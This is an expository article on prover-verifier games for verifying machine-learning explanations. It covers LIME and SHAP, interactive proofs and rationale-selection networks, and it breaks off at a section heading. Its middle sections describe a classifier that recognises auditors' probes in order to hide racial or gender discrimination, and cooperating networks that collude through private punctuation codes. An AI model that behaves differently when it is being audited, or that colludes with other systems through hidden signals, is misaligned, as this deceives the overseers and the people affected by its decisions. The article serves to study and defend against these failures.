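# Verifying machine-learning explanations through prover-verifier games

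## What a prover, a verifier and a checkable explanation are

A prover-verifier game is a way of training or testing machine-learning systems in which one agent, the prover, supplies an explanation or other evidence, and another, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. The prover may be very capable, and it may be dishonest. The verifier is usually weaker, but its designers trust it. The prover's message is called the certificate, and it can be a few words selected from a text, a patch of an image, a written solution to a mathematics problem or a cryptographic proof. Researchers try to set the rewards so that the prover benefits only from explanations that withstand checking. The underlying theory comes from computer science in the 1980s, when researchers worked out how a checker with little computing power can safely rely on a much stronger party.

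### Explanations that persuade without being true

Many classifiers and language models now come with explanations, but readers are often poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their minds. When the suggestion was wrong, participants without experience of AI switched to it in 40.2% of cases, and experienced participants in 32.3%. These rates varied widely with the form of the explanation. Inexperienced participants switched to the wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases when the explanation was text, while experienced participants did so most often when it was a bar chart (59.0%).

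*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the same weakness as "false trust", the share of answers judged correct by users that are in fact incorrect. Participants had a personal stake in judging well, yet they accepted more of a language model's answers when they also saw its reasoning or an explanation of the answer. False trust was lowest when participants saw both the merits and the demerits of an answer. This fits the intuition behind prover-verifier games, many of which assign one agent to argue for the wrong answer.

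### Feature explanations and how a classifier can fool them

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the fact for a model that was not designed to produce explanations. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for producing them, assign each feature of an input (such as a word, a patch of an image or a person's age) a number for its contribution to the prediction.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. To explain one prediction, LIME generates many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the classifier's outputs $f$ by minimising

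$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies $z$ that resemble the original input $x$. A cap on the number of features keeps $g$ short enough to read, and its coefficients are the explanation.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides credit among features using a rule from cooperative game theory. A feature's credit is the change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a model puts a borrower's risk of default at 20% with no information, 50% given only income, 30% given only age, and 90% given both. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after age, so its credit is 45. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after income, so its credit is 25.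 The two credits add up to the 70-point rise from 20% to 90%. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so in practice SHAP fills them in with values from other data.

Such explanations can be useful on models that nobody has tampered with. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

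Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, examined what happens when the model's owner has something to hide. The artificial inputs give the owner an opening. A record with random noise in every field, or one that mixes values from different people, does not look like real data, and an ordinary classifier can learn to spot it. The owner can therefore deploy a two-faced model:

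$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a discriminatory classifier and $\psi$ is an innocuous one whose output depends on a decoy feature. Real applicants get decisions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly probe $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which $f$ decides by race or gender alone. They used COMPAS (records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The table gives the share of held-out cases in which a single decoy pushed the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation. It also gives how often the two-faced model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as $f$. The version built to fool LIME agreed with $f$ every time.

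| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with $f$ (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the decoy received a coefficient of 0.42. Fooling SHAP made the disguised model differ from the biased one in 9% to 25% of cases. Two decoys worked less well against SHAP than one, with success rates of 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the credits add up, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out.

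The attack still worked when *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated it in ten experiments. LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception, where the decoy still came first more often. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers a way to detect the deceptive classifier, and finds SHAP easier to defend than LIME because its artificial inputs are more realistic. An evaluation method in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) scored the correct explanation above the disguised ones every time. However, these defences address only a particular weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that an owner can keep up such a disguise, known as fairwashing, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model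 itself. Publishing the model's predictions does not prevent it.

### Interactive proofs

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that the prover will cheat whenever it can. The simplest proofs in this theory need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. João Ribeiro's lecture notes, *Interactive proof systems and zero-knowledge proofs*, give the example of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but anyone who receives one can check it quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a short, quickly checkable certificate whenever the answer is yes.

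In 1985 two groups of researchers extended the idea by letting the verifier ask questions and toss coins. László Babai, who led one of these efforts, called the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur, and both names have survived in machine learning. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, a paper from 1991, describe an interactive proof as a protocol between a powerful prover and a verifier with limited computing time that meets two conditions. Completeness requires that the verifier almost always accepts a true statement after talking to the honest prover. Soundness requires that the verifier almost never accepts a false one, whatever the prover does. In symbols, with small error rates $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$:

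$$\text{true statement:}\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \ge 1-\varepsilon_c \ \text{ for some prover } P,$$
$$\text{false statement:}\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \le \varepsilon_s \ \text{ for every prover } P^*.$$

By design, completeness requires only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every bad prover, including provers with unlimited computing power that nobody has thought of yet.

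Graph non-isomorphism is the standard example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their vertices. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can send the renaming that turns one into the other. Proving that no renaming works is harder, and nobody knows a general short certificate for it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that whether the problem belongs to NP is still an open question. The verifier cannot easily settle the matter alone either. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) presents an algorithm that improves on earlier ones, but its time bound of $n^{O(\log n)}$ for graphs with $n$ vertices still grows faster than any fixed power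 of $n$.

With a prover to help, the verifier can settle it in a few lines. Given two graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$, each round runs as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose $G_0$ or $G_1$, shuffles the names of its vertices at random, and sends the resulting graph $H$ to the prover.
2. The prover replies with its answer to the question of which graph $H$ came from.
3. The verifier accepts the round if the reply matches the coin, and otherwise rejects the whole proof.

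Suppose $G_0$ is a path on four vertices, with three edges in a row, and $G_1$ is a star on four vertices, in which one vertex has an edge to each of the other three. The star has a vertex with three edges however the verifier shuffles the names, and the path never does, so an honest prover answers correctly every time. If $G_1$ is instead a path whose vertices are named differently, a shuffled copy of either graph is a path with every naming equally likely, so it gives no information about the coin flip. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it is right with probability 1/2.

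The chance that a cheating prover survives $k$ independent rounds is therefore at most $2^{-k}$. After 10 rounds it is 1 in 1,024, and after 20 rounds it is less than one in a million. More rounds can make the error as small as needed, but not zero. Goldreich and colleagues report that interactive proofs with no chance of error on false statements would cover only problems in NP. Interactive proofs that allow a small error cover far more. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that they cover every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

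The protocol works because a cheating prover cannot tell from $H$ which graph the verifier picked. The two-faced classifier, by contrast, succeeds because it can tell an auditor's query from a real applicant's.

A certificate can be correct and checkable without explaining anything. João Ribeiro points out that the verifier in this protocol ends up convinced that the two graphs differ without learning why, and that it seems unable to convince anyone else afterwards.

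Completeness guarantees only that a good enough prover exists. Shu and colleagues tested ten language models as provers on 100 tasks, each with a formal verifier. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, averaged 62 successes over three runs. On 40 tasks that mostly required several rounds of questions, it averaged 21. In eight of those 40, it found the right method but failed to get its proof accepted.

### From proofs to trained agents

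Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early, similar proposal for what it means to understand a model. Under his proposal, a vision algorithm is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct. The blind person is the weak verifier, who cannot do the task alone and must rely on the explanation. To make the test reliable, Christiano gave the human judge two advisors, one friendly and one adversarial, without telling the judge which is which. The friendly advisor and the judge need a strategy that leads to good decisions whatever the adversary does.

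Christiano also identified a serious flaw in the scheme. The judge can run an algorithm that performs well and accept whatever it outputs. No advisor can then mislead the judge, but the judge has to trust an algorithm that nobody understands, which the scheme was meant to avoid. The scheme also requires an adversary as well equipped as the friendly advisor. Otherwise, a judge who believes the more eloquent of the two will look successful.

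When the verifier is a trained classifier, completeness and soundness can be measured as rates. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness as how often the verifier reaches the right class when a cooperative prover helps, and soundness as how often it avoids the wrong class when an adversarial prover tries to mislead it. The verifier may also answer "don't know", which counts as a success for soundness and a failure for completeness. Suppose that, on 1,000 test images, the verifier is right on 950 with the cooperative prover's help, and the adversary tricks it into the wrong class on 30. Completeness is then 95% and soundness 97%. This measured soundness is weaker than soundness in the theory of interactive proofs, which covers every possible prover, because it applies only to the adversary that was trained, and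 a better adversary might lower it.

Since the prover and the verifier both learn, a lot depends on which strategies they settle on. Game theory has two standard notions of such an outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Two drivers are in one if both keep to the right or both keep to the left. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other (the follower) will respond as well as it can. A teacher who publishes a marking scheme, knowing that students will study for it, is a leader. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, use both notions to work out which versions of the game lead to reliable checking.

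### How informative a certificate is

A verifier can decide correctly even when the certificates it receives are uninformative, because a prover and a verifier that cooperate can settle on a private code (collusion). We therefore have to measure informativeness separately. The simplest measure is precision, the probability that an input containing a feature belongs to the class for which the prover offers the feature as evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a collection of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belong to the atheism class, so the word has a precision of 0.99 as evidence for atheism.

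Entropy expresses the same thing as an amount of uncertainty. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

measured in bits. It is 1 bit when the classes are equally likely and 0 when the class is certain. Mutual information, as Wäldchen and colleagues define it for a single feature, is the drop in entropy that comes from learning that the input contains the feature. With two equally common classes the figures are:

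| Precision of the feature | Entropy that remains (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Precision makes a weak feature look more informative than it is, since a feature that points to the right class three times out of four removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty. The definition also covers only inputs that contain the feature, whereas the textbook version of mutual information averages over inputs without it as well. For "Posting", which is missing from 78% of the texts, the textbook version would come to about 0.25 bits (again with equally common classes). The narrower definition makes sense for judging a certificate, since the verifier is given the feature. To score a prover as a whole, Wäldchen and colleagues average the precision of the features it selects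 over all inputs, and show that completeness and soundness can yield a lower bound on that average.

Precision always depends on the data used to measure it. The word "Posting" comes from the headers of newsgroup messages and has nothing to do with religion. The classifier that relied on such words scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup posts and 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading features by hand and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and rose to 69.0% on the websites.

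### Three claims that an explanation may support

Accepting an explanation can mean accepting that the answer is right, that the certificate is informative about the class, or that the model relied on the certificate. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may not support the others. The protocol for graph non-isomorphism establishes that an answer is right without giving a reason for it. The word "Posting" was informative within the newsgroup data, and the classifier did rely on it, yet many of the classifier's answers about websites were wrong.

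The most worrying result comes from the German Credit experiment. Slack and colleagues used a real feature of the data as the decoy, the loan rate as a percentage of income, which sounds like a good reason to turn down an applicant. LIME ranked it first in 91% of held-out cases, even though gender had decided all of them.

A faithful explanation identifies what the model's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weaker sense of the word, calling an explanation "locally faithful" if it matches the classifier's behaviour near the input. LIME estimates that match on artificial copies of the input. If a classifier behaves differently on the copies than on real inputs, the explanation can match its behaviour on the copies and still be wrong about the real input.

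The three claims also need different checks. Comparing answers with known labels shows whether they are right, and counting in a dataset shows whether a feature is informative. Finding out what a model relied on requires either experimenting on the model or building it so that it can rely only on the certificate. Wäldchen and colleagues do the latter by giving their verifier only the selected features, so its decision can depend only on those features. The prover still sees the whole input, and the certificate does not show why the prover chose it.

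## Rationale selection, and how cooperating networks collude

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the first text classifier that could rely only on its certificate. One neural network, the prover, reads a text and picks out some of its words, called the rationale. A second network, the verifier, predicts the label from the rationale alone. Papers in this field usually call the prover the generator and the verifier the predictor. Nobody shows the prover which words to pick. Both networks learn from the accuracy of the verifier's predictions, so the game is purely cooperative.

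### Selecting words and classifying from them alone

Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The networks had to predict one of these ratings and select the words in the review that supported it. For a five-star appearance rating, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

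For a review $x$ with true rating $y$, the prover chooses a mask $z$, in which $z_t$ is 1 if it sends word $t$ and 0 if it does not. The two networks together minimise the average of

$$\bigl(V(z,x)-y\bigr)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|,$$

where $V(z,x)$ is the verifier's prediction from the selected words. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises long rationales. The third counts every switch between selected and unselected words, which penalises scattered ones. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2=2\lambda_1$ when they tested the rationales. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a review then cost $8\lambda_1$, and four words in four different places cost $20\lambda_1$.

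The prover assigns each word a probability of being selected, because a word is either in or out and the selection itself cannot be adjusted a little at a time. Training draws a few selections at random from these probabilities, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more likely. The verifier learns at the same time from the selections the prover sends.

Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discuss which aspect of the beer. The table shows how many of the selected words were in the right sentences. The two rival methods were a linear classifier that uses single words and word pairs, and an attention model, a network that reads the whole text but gives some words more weight.

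| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Prover and verifier | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

Lei and colleagues call this share "precision", but it measures agreement with annotators, not how strongly a word points to a class. The good results also depended on choosing the training data carefully. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell, so words about one aspect help to predict the rating of another. The correlation between the ratings of two aspects averaged 63.5%, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which it was weaker.

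### A code made of punctuation

Since the prover has read the whole text, its choice of words can itself carry a message. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-class example in which the prover sends a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other.

Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are positive, and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The prover works out the class from the full text, then sends a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The verifier classifies all 1,000 reviews correctly, so completeness is 100%. But every review contains a full stop, so the full stop has a precision of only 0.5. It is informative only because the prover sends it for positive reviews.

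This is the simplest form of collusion, which the literature on rationales calls degeneration. The penalties on length encourage it. With the weights above, one punctuation mark incurs a penalty of $5\lambda_1$, while the six-word phrase about the ruby colour incurs $10\lambda_1$. If both lead to the right answer, the training objective is lower with the punctuation mark. The code does not need fixed symbols. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a code in which the prover sends the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other, whatever those words are.

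When the networks collude, the rationale is in a narrow sense a faithful explanation of the verifier's decision, because that decision depends only on the rationale. It is still useless to a reader, because the prover does the actual classification internally, where nobody can inspect it. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a rationale is informative.

### Collusion in trained networks

Yu, Chang and colleagues looked for collusion in the 2016 design. They took passages about appearance from the beer reviews and penalised the prover for sending more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. A classifier that read the full passages was right in 82.3% of cases, while the verifier was right in 76.4%. The prover tended to send colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". For example, it sent only "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that also mentioned a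 "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (foam that clings to the glass).

Most passages about appearance begin with the colour. Yu, Chang and colleagues concluded that the prover used some colour words for positive reviews and others for negative ones, and that this code worked less well on new reviews. The evidence is indirect, since some colours may really be more common in good reviews, and the researchers did not report how often each colour occurs in each class. But the length limit does not fully explain the loss of accuracy, because a version of the game with an adversary reached 80.4% on the same task.

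In a more revealing experiment, Yu, Chang and colleagues had a separate classifier read the full text and pass its predicted class to the prover, which could then encode that class in the words it selected. On a balanced set of appearance passages, the verifier's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.0%, almost the same as with the full text (87.1%). They also trained a classifier on the words that the prover had left out, and it was right in 85.8% of cases, compared with 83.1% when the rationale consisted of random words. The rationales thus let the prover communicate the predicted class almost perfectly, while removing less of the evidence from the text than a random selection did.

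The same thing happened with full reviews that covered several aspects, when the prover could send 10% of the words. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that agreed with the annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%, so choosing the more accurate system would have meant choosing the one with worse explanations.

The prover and verifier can develop a code even if nothing in training aims at one. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the prover sent only a hyphen from a review with a poor aroma rating, and the verifier correctly answered "negative". Early in training, the prover's selections are close to random, and hyphens may by chance come more often from negative reviews. The verifier learns this pattern. Sending hyphens from negative reviews then helps the verifier answer correctly, so the prover learns to send more of them. Rationales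 usually improved when the verifier learned more slowly than the prover, and they were best when its learning rate was about a fifth of the prover's. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed that the two networks share the component that reads the text, so that the verifier cannot get ahead of the prover.

### Interlocking

Two networks can also get stuck on a poor rationale without using a code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. In their example, a text has two sentences and the prover must send one. Sentence 1 is more informative. The table gives the payoff, which is the same for both players and rises as the prediction error falls.

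| | Verifier fitted to sentence 1 | Verifier fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Prover sends sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1. But suppose the prover starts by sending sentence 2 and the verifier has adapted to it, for a payoff of −2. If the prover alone switches to sentence 1, the payoff drops to −10, because the verifier has never learned to use that sentence. If the verifier alone switches, it drops to −20. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, as is the best one.

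Gradual change does not help. Let the prover send sentence 1 with probability $p$, and let the verifier always choose the better of its two options. The loss is then

$$\min\{\,p+20(1-p),\;\; 10p+2(1-p)\,\}.$$

The loss is 2 at $p=0$, climbs to about 7.3 at $p=2/3$, and falls to 1 at $p=1$. Training that moves downhill in small steps stays at $p=0$. Yu, Zhang and colleagues proved that in the general problem, too, the loss is a concave function of the prover's selection probabilities when the verifier is always the best one for the current prover. With any fixed verifier the average loss is a straight line in $p$, and the minimum of several straight lines can bulge upwards but never downwards. Low points therefore lie at the extremes, where the prover always makes the same choice, and some of them, such as $p=0$ here, have a higher loss than others.

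To provoke interlocking, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier on the first sentence of each beer review before joint training. First sentences usually describe appearance, and only 0.2% of the test reviews had their annotated evidence about palate there. After 20 passes of this pretraining, the prover for palate sent the first sentence every time. The verifier was still right 75.6% of the time, because opinions about different aspects of a beer tend to agree.

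In a further test, they put a comma or a full stop before the first sentence, and the choice of mark matched the class in 80% of reviews. The prover for palate again sent the first sentence every time, and accuracy was 82.0%. Their remedy, A2R, adds a second verifier that receives every sentence, weighted by the prover's selection probabilities. The prover learns from this second verifier, and a penalty keeps the two verifiers' predictions close. With A2R, the prover sent the first sentence in only 29.6% of the reviews with added punctuation. After the 20 passes of preparation, though, it still sent the first sentence in 97.0% of reviews.

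### An adversary that reads the leftover text

Under the punctuation code, nearly all the evidence stays in the part of the text that the prover leaves out. Yu, Chang and colleagues used this fact to make collusion costly. They added an adversary, a second classifier that receives only the leftover words and learns to predict the class from them. The prover minimises

$$L_V+\lambda_g\max(L_V-L_A+h,\;0)+\lambda_s S+\lambda_c C.$$

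Here $L_V$ is the verifier's prediction loss, $L_A$ is the adversary's, and $S$ and $C$ penalise rationales that are too long or too fragmented. The second term is zero only if the adversary's loss exceeds the verifier's by at least the margin $h$. For example, when $h=0.5$ and the prover sends a single comma, the two losses are equal if the adversary can classify the rest of the review as well as the verifier decodes the label from the comma. The second term then adds $0.5\lambda_g$ to the prover's loss. To avoid this penalty, the prover has to move real evidence from the remaining text into the rationale.

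Yu, Chang and colleagues proved that a selection minimises this objective if it meets three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the rationale predicts the class as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the leftover text leaves at least $h$ more uncertainty about the class than the rationale does.
- **Compactness:** the rationale is short and comes in few pieces.

The proof assumes that both classifiers can extract all the information in their input. It does not show that a suitable selection exists for a given dataset, or that training will find it.

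The adversary helped most where collusion had been worst. When the prover knew the predicted class, the accuracy of predictions made from the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the verifier's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. Two human evaluators also guessed the sentiment of reviews with the rationale blanked out. They were right 63.5% of the time with the 2016 design and 58.0% with the new one. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the prover evidently still missed a good deal of the evidence.

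Wäldchen and colleagues later used a counterexample with four film reviews to show that a code can satisfy the objective. The reviews below have the same structure.

| Review | Class | Rationale | Leftover text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not good | Negative | The … good | film was not |
| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was |
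| The film was not bad | Positive | The … bad | film was not |

The prover sends "The" where an honest prover would send "not". All four rationales are different, so the verifier can classify every review correctly. Each leftover text occurs once in each class, so the adversary can do no better than chance. Yet the rationales are uninformative. For example, "The" and "good" occur together in one positive and one negative review, so their precision is 0.5.

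The rationales in the table are sufficient and as comprehensive as possible. Apart from its penalty for separate pieces, the objective does not favor "not good" over "The … good". The trick works because the class depends on a combination of two words, neither of which is informative alone. Wäldchen and colleagues do not claim that the trick is likely in real applications, and they suggest that a more careful objective might rule it out. Any proof that this kind of game yields informative rationales would still have to address both the trick and asymmetric feature correlation (AFC), in which some features are concentrated in a few inputs of one class and spread over many of the other.

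### An adversarial prover for each class

Chang and colleagues put the adversary on the other side of the game, where it selects words instead of classifying them. For each class there is a cooperative prover, an adversarial prover and a verifier. In the game for class 0, the cooperative prover $P$ works on texts that belong to class 0, and the adversarial prover $A$ works on texts that belong to class 1. Both select words as evidence for class 0. The verifier does not know which of them sent a certificate $z$, and outputs the probability $D(z)$ that it came from $P$. It minimises

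$$-\Pr[Y=0]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log D(P(X))\mid Y=0\bigr]-\Pr[Y=1]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(A(X))\bigr)\mid Y=1\bigr].$$

In the experiments, each prover simply maximised the average value of $D$ for its own certificates, within limits on length and fragmentation.

A punctuation code fails in this game because the adversary can copy it. Suppose the classes are equally common and 98% of the texts in each contain a comma. If $P$ sends commas, $A$ can send them just as often, and the verifier's best answer is 0.5. Now suppose that "delicious" occurs in 30% of class 0 texts and 5% of class 1 texts. If $P$ sends the word whenever it can, $A$ can match it in only 5% of class 1 texts. The best value of $D$ is then $0.30/(0.30+0.05)$, or about 0.86. The cooperative prover therefore does best with words that the adversary can rarely find.

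Chang and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting. A text is an unordered collection of words, each word occurs independently of the others once the class is fixed, and the provers select each word independently. The theorem has two parts:

1. For any strategy of the cooperative prover, the adversary's best reply is to copy how often each word appears in that prover's rationales, as far as its own texts allow. For word $i$ the frequency is
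$$\Pr[A\text{ sends }i\mid Y=1]=\min\{\Pr[P\text{ sends }i\mid Y=0],\;\Pr[i\text{ occurs}\mid Y=1]\}.$$
2. Against this reply, and under some further assumptions, the cooperative prover does best to select only words that are more common in class 0 than in class 1. Among these, it chooses the set that maximises a quantity closely related to the part of the mutual information that concerns class 0.

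The experiments compared this method with the 2016 design and with a post-hoc method, in which provers learned to select words for a classifier already trained on full texts. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected words that annotators had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the prover selected). A selection that exactly matches the annotators' scores 100.

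| Reviews | 2016 design | Post-hoc method | Adversarial provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon, electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer, appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer, palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

The adversarial method also came first on all three aspects of a set of hotel reviews. Chang and colleagues attribute its poor result on aroma to passages that contain both praise and criticism. Annotators often marked the whole passage, while a prover that argues for one class selects only the part that supports that class. To reach the required length, the prover then sometimes adds words with the right sentiment about something other than aroma.

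The method can also select evidence for the wrong class. In one positive review of a beer's appearance, it selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the true class. For the opposite class, it selected "really light body like water", which comes from the reviewer's comments on how the beer feels in the mouth. Chang and colleagues showed such selections to crowd workers and counted how often they guessed the intended class. For reviews with several aspects, the workers also had to name the right aspect. The adversarial method did best in nearly every comparison. One exception was hotel cleanliness, where its misleading rationales fooled workers about the sentiment 69% of the time but often came from comments on other aspects.

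These tests measure whether rationales look right to people, not whether they are informative in the data. The method relies on the theorem for informativeness, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out three limits. The theorem assumes that features occur independently, which is unrealistic for text, including the reviews in the experiments. It has the provers select one feature at a time, without context, although the experiments dropped this restriction. It also assumes that all players play optimally, and doesn't quantify how informative the rationales are when players fall short of that.

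The four film reviews show how much the first two assumptions matter. The words "good", "bad" and "not" each occur in one positive and one negative review, and the other words occur in all four, so no word is more common in either class. A prover that follows the theorem therefore has nothing to select, even though any reader can classify the reviews.

### Spurious correlations from clean data

When a classifier relies on irrelevant words, the usual suspect is the data. The correlated beer ratings were a problem of this kind, and Lei and colleagues dealt with it by choosing their training reviews. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that the cooperative game can create such correlations by itself, even when the data contain none. A word $T$ may be independent of the class $Y$ in the dataset, but the verifier never sees the dataset. It sees what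 a particular prover $g$ has selected, and there the two can be related:

$$\Pr[Y\mid T]=\Pr[Y]\quad\text{but}\quad \Pr[Y\mid T,g]\neq\Pr[Y].$$

To test the idea, Liu, Niu and colleagues removed accuracy from the prover's objective, so that it learned only to send about 10% of each beer review, in effect at random. A verifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a classifier trained on full reviews. But that classifier was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. The researchers infer that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the verifier had learned meaningless patterns.

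The 58% may underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because a classifier trained on full reviews may handle fragments badly. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so part of it is ordinary memorisation. That figure is still enough to mislead the prover, which learns from the verifier's performance on the training data.

The proposed remedy, called A2I, again uses an adversarial prover. In the version for two classes, the adversary $A$ selects words from each text that make the current verifier $V$ give the wrong class. The cooperative prover $P$ and the verifier then minimise

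$$H_c\bigl(Y,\,V(P(X))\bigr)+H_c\bigl([\tfrac12,\tfrac12],\,V(A(X))\bigr),$$

where $H_c(a,b)$ is the cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the prediction $b$ equals the target $a$. The second term affects only the verifier, and teaches it to answer "fifty-fifty" to whatever the adversary selects. Suppose that the verifier has come to read a full stop as "positive". The adversary finds full stops in negative reviews and sends them, and the verifier learns to be less sure about full stops.

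Real evidence may suffer too, since a negative review can contain some praise. Liu, Niu and colleagues therefore worked out how confident the verifier remains. Let $P_1$ be the rate at which the cooperative prover sends a phrase from positive reviews, and $P_2$ the rate at which the adversary sends it from negative ones. The verifier's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}.$$

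If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this confidence is never below 0.75, so the verifier still gives the right answer. However, the same arithmetic applies to a full stop. If both provers can always find one, $P_1=P_2$ and the confidence is 0.75, which is enough for the code to keep working. The remedy does change the prover's incentive. A phrase that the adversary finds only a fifth as often gives a confidence of about 0.92, so the prover does better with real evidence if it can find any.

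Training seems to follow this incentive. Liu, Niu and colleagues trained an adversary that could usually make the 2016 design's verifier give the wrong class. With A2I, the adversary's success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would give. A2I also improved agreement with annotators. With rationales of about 10% of the text, it raised the 2016 design's F1 score from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma, and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

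The problem persists with larger networks. The figures above come from small recurrent networks, which most of the earlier work also used. With BERT, a larger pretrained language model, the 2016 design scored only 20.0 for beer appearance, although the set-up differed in other ways too. The best version with A2I reached 33.6.

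## The original prover-verifier game and the order of moves

The rationale games start with a cooperative prover, and later designs add an adversary to stop collusion. Anil and colleagues gave both roles to a single prover. In their game, the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to say "yes", whether or not that is the correct answer. With these rewards, the game can produce either a reliable way to check answers or messages that carry no information, depending on which player commits to a strategy first.

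### One prover that always argues for "yes"

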